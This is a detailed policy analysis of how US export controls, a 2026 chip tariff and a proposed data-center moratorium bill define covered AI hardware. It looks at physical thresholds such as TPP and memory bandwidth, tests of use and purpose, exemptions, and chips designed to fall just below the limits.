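If a data center starts giving covered companies more than the permitted computing power after the chips arrive, the party responsible must then get authorization from BIS. BIS treats the change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a transfer within the country, even though no chip moves. The duty to get authorization applies to whoever has the chips, including an operator who took no part in importing them. A seller that ships without a license must notify the recipient of this duty in writing. Data centers that provided such access before the rule appeared have 90 days from November 19 to get a license.

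BIS also claims that part of the restriction dates from October 2023, when the regulations began requiring a license for exports of advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China or another listed place. According to Holland & Knight, BIS reads this requirement as having always covered cases where such an entity remotely uses more than half of a data center's computing power. The older control has no threshold of 12 million TPP, so it could cover a data center with 100 H100s that rents 60 of them to a Chinese company, although those 60 chips total only 950,400 TPP. The new section covers a data center with 20,000 H100s that rents 800 to the same company, although those chips are only 4 percent of its capacity.

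**Recommender systems.** The license requirement does not apply to computing power provided exclusively for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that suggests products to online shoppers. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. A system that generates new text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify, even if it also makes recommendations. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. According to Katten, the report must include the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks the supplier made.

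BIS evidently concluded that a Chinese retailer poses little danger when it uses thousands of chips to rank products, even though those chips could train a frontier model. A definition based only on physical characteristics could not exempt that use.

### The physical test that comes first

Section 744.24 regulates uses and users, but only for hardware that earlier rules defined by its physical properties and, below a TPP of 4,800, also by its design purpose. It applies to chips in entry 3A090 of the control list, except those in paragraph c, and to the computers in a matching entry. Greenberg Traurig notes that the new rule does not change the technical parameters of these entries.

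The effect is clearest with weak chips. Suppose a data center in Norway rents 20,000 chips with a TPP of 1,500 each to a Chinese company that trains language models. Their total is 30 million TPP, two and a half times the threshold. But each chip is below the lowest limit in entry 3A090, so none of them counts, and the data center's supplier needs no license under the new section. This makes no sense if only use matters, because the company can train much the same model with these chips as with chips that count.

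BIS has a practical reason to start with a list. Without one, every supplier of computers to a foreign data center would have to investigate that data center's customers. With the list, sellers only have to do this for a small group of products, which they can identify from a datasheet. The November rule is therefore evidence that a government considers use worth regulating, but not that use alone can define covered hardware.

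### One cluster by day and by night

Consider a data center in Germany with 1,000 H100s, or 15.84 million TPP. During the day the whole cluster runs a recommender system for a retailer with headquarters in China. The chips are on the control list, the retailer is a covered company and its access exceeds 12 million TPP. The supplier can rely on the exclusion as long as it files the report. At night the cluster works on a language model, and whether anyone needs a license depends on whose model it is:

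| Night use | Night access by or for a covered company | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| A German hospital runs its own model on all the chips | None | Probably not |
| The Chinese retailer trains a model on all the chips | 15.84 million TPP | Yes |
| A German start-up trains a model for a Chinese bank on all the chips | 15.84 million TPP | Yes |
| The Chinese retailer trains a model on 500 chips | 7.92 million TPP | Unclear |

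In the hospital's case, everything the covered company receives is for the recommender system. The answer is only "probably not" because the wording leaves some doubt. In WilmerHale's summary, the data center must provide computing power "only" for a recommender system, which could disqualify a data center that does anything else from the exemption. Holland & Knight describe an exemption for computing power provided exclusively for such systems, which fits the hospital's case better.

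The retailer's smaller training run is a harder case. If BIS disregards the computing power used for recommendations, only 7.92 million TPP remain and the operator needs no license. If any other use ends the exclusion for that customer, the daytime access counts again and the total exceeds the threshold. The word "exclusively" favors the stricter reading, so a careful operator would apply for a license.

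An ordinary software update could end the exclusion even for the daytime use, changing the legal status of 1,000 chips. If the retailer replaces its ranking software with a general language model that also writes product descriptions, the system no longer qualifies because it generates new text. A general model that only ranks products might not qualify either, since its maker did not design it exclusively for that purpose.

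If the retailer begins its night training a year after delivery, the supplier cannot directly detect it. The operator can see that the retailer now uses the chips at night, but may not know what for. Whether technical checks could reveal the purpose is a question about verification, and the rule mainly depends on the operator asking. The use-based test draws the distinction that matters to BIS, but it works only if someone finds out that the use has changed.

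### Whether BIS has the authority

The main legal objection is that renting out computing power is a service, while export law concerns the movement of goods, software and technology. BIS used to hold this view. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. WilmerHale quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

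BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended the export control statute to remote access through cloud services. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed new legislation. The bill has not become law, and WilmerHale concludes that BIS's authority for all parts of the rule is unclear.

BIS replies that the rule is a logical extension of existing controls, according to Greenberg Traurig. Companies from the listed countries already need a license to obtain the chips, and the rule keeps them from accessing large numbers of the same chips remotely. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*, the Commerce Department similarly presented the rule as a way to stop companies from circumventing restrictions through data centers in third countries. This explains why BIS wanted the rule, but a good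 purpose doesn't give the agency legal authority to issue it.

The stronger reply is that BIS attaches the duty to hardware. When a supplier ships chips to a data center in Norway, goods cross a border, and export rules have long taken into account what a recipient will do with goods. The objection therefore has little force against this part of the rule. It has more force when the rule is applied to an operator that already has its chips and signs a new customer, because BIS then relies on treating the change of use as a transfer within the country. The export regulations define such a transfer to include a change of end use, but BIS's earlier opinions suggest that it did not apply this idea to ordinary cloud services.

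BIS's position is weakest for data centers that served covered companies before the rule and still do. Their use hasn't changed, so it's hard to say what transfer they would be making. WilmerHale observes that the rule does not identify which prohibition makes these data centers need a license. According to Greenberg Traurig, those that don't get one would face future export restrictions, which suggests that BIS may rely on its power to cut off further supplies.

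The claim that the restriction dates from 2023 adds to the dispute. BIS advises companies that violated the older control to disclose the violation voluntarily. But its May 2025 policy statement only described training for Chinese companies as a warning sign of certain weapons and intelligence uses, which would be an odd way to describe something already prohibited in general. BIS (2026) also told bona fide data center operators that its May 2026 guidance did not require them to stop using the chips they had. A company that read these documents could reasonably have believed that renting out its chips was lawful.

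### Whether companies can comply

Even if the rule is lawful, companies may struggle to get the information it requires. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers and operators may need information about their customers' customers, including who owns them and how they use the capacity. Existing contracts may not give an operator the right to ask. A reseller in Singapore that rents 1,000 H100s and divides them among fifty clients could refuse to name the clients, and the operator might have no contractual right to end the service.

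The rule's wording creates further difficulties. The 90-day transition applies to data centers that already provide "significant" computing power. WilmerHale says the rule does not specifically define that term, although BIS seems to have the 12 million threshold in mind. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it unclear which existing arrangements qualify. Katten points to a contradiction over recommender systems. The regulation excludes them, but under the preamble, operators serving them may continue for 90 days and then need a license. Katten therefore advises companies to confirm that the exclusion is available before relying on it.

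BIS has addressed some of these concerns in the rule. The threshold exempts small rentals, a supplier can overcome the presumption of knowledge by resolving its doubts, and the rule specifies what customer information BIS expects to see. Companies can ask for further changes in their comments.

The law firm Katten recommends that operators comply by checking who owns their customers, obtaining written statements of what customers will use the chips for, including model training, and keeping a running total of computing power across linked sites. It also recommends that new contracts prohibit use for covered companies and resale to them, and let the operator audit, suspend or terminate the service. A large provider with a legal department can do this, and the checks resemble those that banks make on their clients. They give the operator a record of what the customer promised and a right to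 act if the promise is false. But the operator must still discover that it is false, because a customer who intends to train a forbidden model will sign the same statement as one who doesn't.

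## The case for combining physical limits with tests of purpose or use

A physical limit alone burdens owners who do nothing of concern, while a test of use alone would make every seller of computers investigate its customers. A combined definition is meant to avoid both problems. The physical limit determines which hardware the rule could cover, so sellers of most hardware can ignore the rule. A test of purpose or use then exempts hardware that falls within the physical limit but that the rule isn't aimed at.

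The effect of combining a physical limit with a second test depends largely on what the second test examines and how the law joins the two. In the US export rule of October 2023, the second test is what the maker designed the chip for. In a US tariff of January 2026, it is what the importer intends to do with the chip. A Senate bill of March 2026 covers a facility if it meets either a physical test or a test of use, so failing one test does not exempt a facility that meets the other.

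### Chips designed or marketed for data centers

BIS added the phrase "designed or marketed for use in datacenters" in 2023 to cover weaker data-center chips without also covering gaming cards. CSET explains that BIS wanted to leave out advanced chips that would be hard to use in data centers for training large AI systems. Either a chip's features or its maker's public marketing, such as a press release recommending it for data centers, can meet this test. A chip with a data-center connection socket may therefore count even if it is marketed only for games.

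Two Nvidia cards show the effect of this test. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* gives the L4, a data-center card, and the RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card, the same TPP of 1,936. The L4's die is 294 square millimeters, which gives it a performance density of about 6.6, above the limit of 5.92. Nvidia therefore needs a license to sell the L4 in China, but can sell the RTX 4070 Ti there without one.

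For chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, the maker's purpose determines only which procedure the exporter must follow, whereas below 4,800 it determines whether the rule covers the chip at all. *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China (updated)*, by James, notes that the RTX 4090 gaming card is clearly over that limit, so the control list covers it whatever Nvidia designed it for. But according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), chips this fast can use a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) if their makers did not design or market them for data centers. The H100 doesn't qualify because Nvidia designed it for data centers.

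| Chip | Market | TPP | Export to China under the 2023 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Data centers | 15,840 | Regular license, usually refused |
| L4 | Data centers | 1,936 | Regular license |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | Above 4,800 | Notice to BIS 25 days ahead |
| RTX 4090D | Gaming, for China | Below 4,800 | No license |
| RTX 4070 Ti | Gaming | 1,936 | No license |

BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) lists what an exporter must include in its notice before shipping RTX 4090s to China: the card's TPP and performance density, the buyer and end user, the quantity and value, and the expected use. The exporter must also include a datasheet or other document showing whether the maker designed and marketed the card for data centers or for consumers. Within 25 days BIS either confirms that the exporter can use the exception or tells it to apply for a license.

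Passing the purpose test doesn't guarantee approval. BIS declined to publish a list of eligible chips because it also considers the end user, the end use and the volume. It could therefore accept a notice to export ten RTX 4090s to a film studio but object to a notice to export 10,000 to an AI company. The RTX 4090 faces a physical limit, then a test of purpose and then, for exports to China, a review of use.

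The rules are less clear about Chinese companies outside China. CSET concluded that a shipment of RTX 4090s to a ByteDance subsidiary in the United Kingdom would need no license. The later BIS document requires notice for exports to any entity with headquarters in China, "wherever located". An exporter would be safer following BIS. In April 2024 BIS split the exception in two, with NAC for shipments that require notice and a separate exception for those that don't.

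Buyers can use hardware for purposes its maker didn't intend, and people do use gaming cards for AI. BIS limited this risk by keeping the fastest gaming cards on the control list and easing only the procedure for exporting them.

### The two windows in the January 2026 tariff

President Trump signed Proclamation 11002 on January 14, 2026, and it took effect the next day. It imposes a 25 percent duty under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), applies the duty to what it describes as a very narrow category of chips, and only when importing them does not help build up the US technology supply chain.

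The physical boundary starts with three customs codes for data-processing machines and their parts. Within those codes, the annex in the Federal Register limits the duty to products that are, or contain, a logic chip in one of two windows:

- a TPP above 14,000 and below 17,500, with memory bandwidth above 4,500 and below 5,000 gigabytes per second
- a TPP above 20,800 and below 21,100, with memory bandwidth above 5,800 and below 6,200 gigabytes per second

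Bandwidth here means the total between the chip and its working memory, including memory in the same package but excluding memory the chip reaches over a network.

The H200 has essentially the same processing speed as the H100, but faster memory. Nvidia specifies 4,800 gigabytes per second for the H200 and 3,350 for the standard server version of the H100, so only the H200 falls in the first window. AMD's MI325X falls in the second window.

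| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Does the duty apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,840 | 3,350 | No, bandwidth too low |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,840 | 4,800 | Yes, unless the use is exempt |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes, unless the use is exempt |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | About 8,000 | No, TPP too high |

A server with eight H200s is also inside the boundary, even though its total TPP exceeds the ceiling, because the annex measures TPP for each chip.

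The tariff has performance ceilings because it is aimed at chips bound for China rather than at the most capable AI hardware. A B200 is more than twice as fast as an H200 but is exempt. Buchwald and Eadicicco (2026) report in *Trump enacts 25% tariff on chips* that Trump had promised to let Nvidia sell the H200 in China if the government got a 25 percent cut. The White House fact sheet named the H200 and the MI325X, although the annex names no chips. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* connects the tariff to the export rule that BIS issued at the same time. That rule requires the chips to be tested in a US laboratory. Because they are made abroad, they must pass through US customs to get there, and the government can collect the duty at that point.

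Importers can often get a refund, called drawback, of the duty on goods they later export. The proclamation rules this out because importers could otherwise reclaim the duty on chips bound for China. The windows cover two products, and the exempt uses separate the chips that stay in the United States from those that leave.

### Exempt uses and how an importer claims them

The annex gives each exempt use its own customs heading:

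| Heading | Exempt use in the United States |
|---|---|
| 9903.79.03 | Data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI inference, training, simulation or synthetic data |
| 9903.79.04 | Repairs or replacements |
| 9903.79.05 | Research and development |
| 9903.79.06 | Startups |
| 9903.79.07 | Consumer electronics outside data centers, including gaming, workstations and cars |
| 9903.79.08 | Civil industry outside data centers, such as factory robotics |
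| 9903.79.09 | The public sector |

The Secretary of Commerce can add other uses that strengthen the domestic supply chain.

Some of these exemptions don't depend on what the chip computes. A startup qualifies because of its legal status as an "emerging growth company". Mondaq's *Presidential Action On Semiconductors And Critical Minerals Under Section 232* describes this as a company with annual revenue below $1 billion, so a "startup" could be quite large. The data-center exemption has its own physical minimum of 100 megawatts. At up to 700 watts per chip, that could supply more than 140,000 H200s, before counting cooling and other equipment.

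An established company that puts H200s in a new 30-megawatt data center to serve a chatbot therefore seems to owe the duty, although its chips stay in the country and do much the same work as those in a larger data center. The company might instead claim to be doing research and development, which the annex defines to include the "design, development and improvement of prototypes". That could describe much of an AI company's work. Mondaq calls some of the exempt categories vague and says customs may have to clarify them.

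Claiming an exemption takes little effort. According to US Customs and Border Protection's (CBP) *GUIDANCE*, the importer enters the goods under the heading for the exempt use and pays no additional duty. Importers of products that have the same three customs codes but fall outside the physical windows also owe no additional duty, but they must still file under a separate heading.

The CBP instructions don't specify what evidence an importer needs. White & Case point out that for other imports whose duty depends on use, such as farm machinery, CBP requires importers to keep and submit documents proving actual use. The proclamation lets the Secretary of Commerce decide whether to require end-use certificates for this tariff. EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026) advises importers to set up their own certificates and records and to keep exempt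 stock separate.

The proclamation, its annex and the CBP guidance also have no specific rule for a later change of use. Suppose a company imports 1,000 H200s for a large US data center, runs them there for six months and then sells them to an exporter with a license for China. The company's declaration was true when it was made, but the chips end up in the use the tariff is meant to tax. CBP might apply its general rules on actual use and demand the duty. The three documents don't set a minimum period of use, require the company to report the sale or determine whether the company or the exporter would owe the duty.

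### What a false declaration is worth

According to *The Same Chip, 25 Percent or Zero*, an article by the customs broker Joffroy, an importer owes either $25,000 or nothing on the same $100,000 entry, depending on the declared use and whether the importer can support it.

Suppose an H200 costs $30,000, so the duty is $7,500. A company that needs 40,000 of them for a 60-megawatt data center would owe $300 million, but it would owe nothing if it declared that the site will need more than 100 megawatts.

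Whether the false declaration pays depends on the chance that customs detects it and on the penalty. Let *p* be the chance of detection, and suppose that customs then collects the unpaid duty plus a penalty of *k* times the duty. The expected cost of lying is:

*p* × (1 + *k*) × $7,500 per chip

Lying is cheaper than paying the duty whenever *p* is less than 1 ÷ (1 + *k*). That means a chance of detection below 50 percent if the penalty equals the duty, or below 20 percent if the penalty is four times the duty. If customs catches one false claim in a hundred, the penalty must be 99 times the duty to remove the incentive to lie. That is $742,500 per chip, or nearly 25 times the chip's price. The calculation leaves out criminal liability and damage to the company's reputation, which may deter a large company more than the fine.

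Customs has a better chance of catching false claims about chips bound for China. The January rule from BIS (2026) requires the exporter to apply for a license, so an importer who declares a US data center and soon afterward seeks a license for the same chips leaves contradictory records with two agencies. Smugglers leave no export record, but they can bring chips to China without passing through the United States. A domestic data center below 100 megawatts creates no second record of this kind, so customs would have to check the site's power supply and plans.

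### Where the tariff stands

In late November 2026 the tariff appeared to remain in force with its exemptions, though their future was uncertain. The proclamation required the Secretary of Commerce to report on the market for data-center chips by July 1, so the president could decide whether to change the duty. According to The Next Web's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, the report was still unpublished in late August. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* covered a separate report that the government might drop the data-center exemption. The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026) reports that on September 2 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described a "targeted" policy that would spare companies producing in the United States. Exemptions would then depend on where the seller invests rather than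 how the buyer uses the chip.

On November 25, the government proposed separate tariffs on 14 economies under a law against unfair trade practices. Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't* reports that the proposal exempts servers and chips, apart from some imports from China, and that a final decision is due by March 11. The Korean newspaper article *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져* (안, 2026) explains that the proposal leaves out semiconductors because section 232 tariffs already apply to them. The Taiwanese government noted at the time that Washington had not yet announced broader semiconductor rates, according to 聯合新聞網's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*.

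*Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) overstates the effect of the data-center exemption by crediting it with letting $143.2 billion of processing units enter the United States almost free of the duty in the first half of 2026. Servers with B200s or other chips outside the windows would owe nothing even without the exemption. Ending it would therefore have a large effect only if the government also widened the physical boundary.

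The trade association CCIA estimates in *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) that such a wider tariff, with a 25 percent duty on semiconductors and servers for data centers, would cost about $180 billion a year. The Next Web explains the calculation: computing equipment makes up 78 percent of a data center's cost and 80 percent of that equipment is imported, so the effective tax on construction is 0.78 × 0.80 × 25 percent, or 15.6 percent. CCIA's members include companies that would pay the duty, and the 80 percent figure is an estimate. CCIA wants the government to keep the exemption and remove the 100-megawatt minimum, which would help smaller data centers that now seem to fall outside the exemption.

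### A bill that joins the tests by "or"

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on March 25, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs and the effects of data centers. Its definition applies to buildings and equipment on a single site or connected sites, under common ownership or operation. Such a facility counts as an AI data center if it meets either of two conditions:

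- someone uses it to develop or operate AI models "at scale"
- its power capacity or peak load exceeds 20 megawatts, and its design or equipment can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cool components directly with liquid

The equipment test separates dense modern data centers from older ones that draw as much power in total. Four eight-chip H100 servers in one rack need 22.4 kilowatts for the chips alone, so an ordinary rack of AI servers can exceed the limit. But climate researchers also use dense, liquid-cooled supercomputers. If such a machine needs 25 megawatts, the bill covers it even if the owner proves that it never runs an AI model.

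The condition about use can also cover facilities that the physical condition misses. A facility with 10,000 H100s needs 7 megawatts for its chips and might stay below 20 megawatts in total, which would put it outside the physical condition. Its aggregate TPP of 158 million is about 13 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule on remote access, so it could train a large model. The words "at scale" would probably cover it, but the bill doesn't define them, so the operator of a smaller site could not be sure whether it was covered.

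An exemption has the opposite effect because it joins the tests by "and". The tariff applies only if a chip is inside a window and its use is not exempt. The difference shows in an invented country with 100 data centers and a physical limit of 20 megawatts:

| Data centers | Number | Above the limit "and" AI use | Above the limit "or" AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the limit, AI at scale | 30 | 30 | 30 |
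| Above the limit, other work | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Below the limit, AI at scale | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Below the limit, other work | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Total covered | 100 | 30 | 60 |

With accurate information, the "and" rule misses ten data centers that run AI at scale, while the "or" rule covers 20 that do other work. If all 40 AI operators claim to do other work and nobody can disprove it, the "and" rule covers no data centers, but the "or" rule still covers the 50 above the limit. Under the "or" rule, a false claim helps only an operator below the limit.

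For exports, the same bill combines a physical definition with a test of use. It defines computing hardware broadly, as semiconductors, integrated circuits and any product that contains them. It then prohibits exporting this hardware to countries without comparable laws if it is for use in an AI data center or for training or deploying AI models at scale. An office laptop meets the hardware definition, but the ban applies only if the laptop is exported for one of those uses. Because the definition is so broad, exporters would have to know how a wide range of products will be used. BIS avoids this difficulty by starting with a short list of chips.

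### Who has to prove what

If nobody can establish how an owner uses a chip, whether the chip is covered depends on who has the burden of proof. An exemption usually puts that burden on the person claiming it, so the chip stays covered. A rule that applies only to a named use puts the burden on the government, so the chip is not covered, even though the two rules can describe exactly the same uses.

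| Design | Who establishes the physical facts | Who establishes purpose or use | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 export rule, RTX 4090 to China | Exporter, with help from the maker if needed | Exporter, with a datasheet and the expected use | The exporter needs a license |
| January 2026 tariff | Importer | Importer, by declaration, with no set form of proof | Duty should apply, if customs asks |
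| Moratorium bill, above 20 megawatts | Government, by inspection | Nobody needs to | The ban still applies |
| Moratorium bill, below 20 megawatts | Not needed for coverage by use | Government, probably | The site can probably expand |

The entries for the bill are partly inferred, because the bill doesn't explicitly assign the burden. It lets the Secretary of Energy issue subpoenas, send operators written questions, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. These powers would matter most for sites below 20 megawatts. An inspector can read a site's electrical capacity from its equipment, but the government would need operating records to prove that a small site runs AI models at scale.

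An exporter of gaming cards with a TPP below 4,800 classifies the cards itself and doesn't have to send BIS any proof. If BIS disagrees, it has to challenge the classification afterward. The exporter faces a heavier burden only at 4,800 and above, where an error would let a more powerful chip be exported.

A government can also base the release on identity. Holland & Knight explains that under the November 2026 rule, factories that make or package certain advanced chips need a license to transfer them unless the chip's designer has "approved" or "authorized" status. The factory can check the designer's status without learning what a future buyer will compute. But a designer may fail to qualify for reasons unrelated to its product. Israeli companies, for example, can't qualify as "authorized", so those without approval face immediate disruption.

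### Whether exemptions bring back the problem of proving use

Critics of combined definitions can object that a physical limit was supposed to spare officials from investigating how chips are used, and that every exemption makes them investigate it again. If an owner can get a covered chip exempted by claiming a qualifying use, the reliability of the whole rule depends on checking those claims.

The objection is right about exemptions based on actual use, but the size of the problem depends on how many owners claim them. If a registry covers 100,000 chips and owners claim an exemption for 2,000, inspectors can concentrate on those 2,000. The January tariff's exemptions, by contrast, include most plausible domestic uses of an H200, so nearly every importer who plans to keep the chips in the United States has a reason to claim one. The physical windows reduce the number of products that customs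 must consider, but not the share of them for which it must rely on the importer's stated use.

The objection is weaker against a test of the maker's purpose, because an exporter of RTX 4070 Tis doesn't have to predict what a thousand buyers will do, and a false statement by one of them doesn't change the card's classification. The drawback is that the rule will exempt some cards that buyers use for AI. Whether that is acceptable depends on how well those cards can substitute for data-center chips.

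A legislator can also choose exemptions that depend on facts other people record. A utility knows whether a site has a connection above 100 megawatts, and a startup's accounts show its revenue. It is much harder to establish whether a company used a particular chip for research or for serving customers during the year, especially if it did both.

The tariffs proposed in November 2026 would exempt products instead of uses. CCIA had asked in October for the data-center exemption to cover these tariffs too, but 안 reports that the proposal excludes information technology equipment regardless of its use. An importer of an exempt server would have to prove only that it is a server. That would make the exemption much easier to administer, but it would give the same relief to a server that trains AI models and one that stores payroll records.

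## Whether physical thresholds keep catching the right hardware

A combined definition still begins with a physical limit, which stays fixed until someone amends the rule, while chips change every year. A maker can design a chip to fall just below the limit. AI work can come to depend on a property that the rule doesn't measure. Gaming cards can become fast enough to exceed a limit meant for data-center chips. All three problems have arisen under the US export controls since 2022, so the record of those controls is the best available evidence on whether physical definitions last.

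### The link-speed limit of 2022

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it reached both a processing limit and a data-transfer limit. eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules* gives these as 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 600 gigabytes per second between the chip and other chips. The processing limit equals what is now a TPP of 4,800. The transfer limit mattered because chips training a large model together constantly exchange intermediate results, and slow links make them wait for each other.

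Since a chip had to reach both limits to be covered, a maker could escape the rule by keeping either figure below its limit. Nvidia's A100 had links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. By early November 2022, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a similar chip with links of 400 gigabytes per second. In March 2023 it announced the H800, an H100 with slower links.

*Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that link speed was too easy to manipulate because a maker could understate it, or sell a chip with a "configurable" speed that the buyer raised later. The rule already addressed the second possibility by covering chips that "have or are programmable to have" the listed speed, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Nvidia said that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit, The Express Tribune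 reported. CSIS names no chip whose speed a maker understated or a buyer raised. The documented problem is that the chips remained very useful even though Nvidia did slow their links.

Sources disagree about how useful these chips remained. ETCentric's *Nvidia Offers Advanced Chip to Clear U.S. Export Control List* reports that an analyst at CCS Insight saw the A800 as a significant downgrade for data centers that use thousands of chips. A year later, BIS concluded that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. The Chinese company DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model in less than two months on 2,048 H800s. That supports BIS's conclusion, although a cluster of 2,048 chips doesn't show how much the slower links would reduce performance in a cluster of 100,000.

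In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it had stopped using link speed to identify restricted chips. In a reply to a commenter in the same rule, BIS said it had kept this test, but the revised limits in entry 3A090 do not include it. Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit in a way that enabled AI work, she would control it "the very next day". In practice, Nvidia could sell the H800 to China for nearly seven months and the A800 for about a year.

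### How narrowly the H20 passed

Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, lists its speed as 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 296 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Both give the same TPP:

148 × 16 = 296 × 8 = 2,368

The H20's performance density depends on its logic area. Nvidia gives the area of the H100's die as 814 square millimeters, and the H20, a chip of the same generation, reportedly uses the same die. Its density is then 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.91. The lower tier of the 2023 limits, paragraph b, offers two ways to be covered, and the H20 narrowly misses both:

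| Ways into paragraph b | H20's TPP of 2,368 | H20's density of 2.91 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of at least 2,400 and density of at least 1.6 | Too low by 32 | High enough |
| TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 3.2 | High enough | Too low by 0.29 |

If the H20 had been 1.4 percent faster, its TPP would have been 2,400, and Nvidia would have had to notify BIS before shipping it to China. The exact die area doesn't change this, because the H20 stays below the density limit with any logic area above 740 square millimeters.

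A maker can lower a chip's density by switching off processing units on a large die, which reduces the speed but not the area. Cutting a large chip into smaller ones doesn't lower the density. If the H20 uses the H100's die, it has the same area but only 15 percent of the TPP. Switching off units uses more silicon for a given speed, because each slow chip takes up as much of a wafer as a fast one.

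### Why a slow chip was good at inference

A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each one. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes per second, so if the parameters take up 70 gigabytes, it can produce at most about 48 tokens per second for a single user, however fast it calculates. Published specifications usually list the H20's memory bandwidth as 4,000 gigabytes per second, which allows about 57 tokens per second, or 19 percent more. This is close to the 20 percent advantage in inference speed that the Institute for Progress reports, using a figure from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

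The H20's advantage disappears when a chip serves many users together. The chip can then read the parameters once for everyone, so memory matters less and arithmetic matters more. If each parameter takes up one byte and requires two operations per token, the H20 reaches the limit of its arithmetic at about 37 simultaneous users, and the H100 overtakes it at about 44. Including the memory that each user's conversation needs would help the H20. The figure of 20 percent therefore applies only to some kinds of inference.

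Inference had also become part of developing models. Companies use it to generate synthetic training data and in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results. The Institute for Progress argues that the controls were written when inference played only a small part in frontier development. Speed had since become a worse guide to what a chip could contribute, even though the limits and the H20 hadn't changed.

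In December 2024, the government restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, but only when the memory was sold separately. A Chinese company could still buy an H20 with the memory attached. The Institute for Progress proposed two ways to close this gap. BIS could restrict data-center chips packaged with memory that it already controls, which would reuse existing definitions, or it could add memory bandwidth to the limits, which would be easier to adjust later.

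### A control on supercomputers catches the H20

In April 2025, the Institute for Progress cited reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s, or about 1.3 million chips. It argued that BIS could stop the shipments without amending its limits, because a separate rule restricted even less powerful chips if they were going into a supercomputer in China.

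The regulations define a supercomputer as a system that reaches 100 petaflops on 64-bit numbers or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers within 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.) The Institute for Progress calculates that about 2,700 H20s would reach the 32-bit threshold, and estimates that they would take up about 15,300 cubic feet in standard racks, well within the volume limit. The calculation uses the chip's speed of 74 trillion operations per second in TF32, a format that drops some digits to save time. At the H20's ordinary 32-bit speed of 44 trillion, it would take about 4,500 chips. Either way, the order was large enough for hundreds of such clusters.

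Soon afterward, according to an editor's note on the Institute's article, Nvidia disclosed that the government had invoked the supercomputer restriction against H20 exports. The government had thus restricted a chip that the main physical limits missed, using an existing control on use rather than a new rule.

But the case doesn't show that use can replace physical measurement. The definition of a supercomputer is physical, and its volume limit could become outdated as chips and cooling change. The Institute for Progress also relied on indirect evidence of use, mainly the size of the order and a Tencent code repository that mentioned H20s in instructions for fine-tuning its Hunyuan-Large model. A buyer can enlarge a cluster after delivery, too. A commenter had warned BIS that Chinese operators might quietly upgrade a computer past the threshold with parts from other suppliers, which made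 the threshold a "moving target" for exporters.

### The ceilings of January 2026

Nine months after the government acted against the H20, it eased export licensing for much faster chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that BIS would deny licenses to export chips from the United States to China if they have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS reviews applications for these chips case by case if the exporter meets a list of conditions. The chips remain on the control list, so exporters still need a license.

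The rule names the Nvidia H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, which is 81, or 0.4 percent, below the ceiling. BIS seems to have chosen this limit to fit existing products, whereas Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit a limit. The tariff of Proclamation 11002, which followed a day later, uses the same two measures, as Mondaq (2026) notes.

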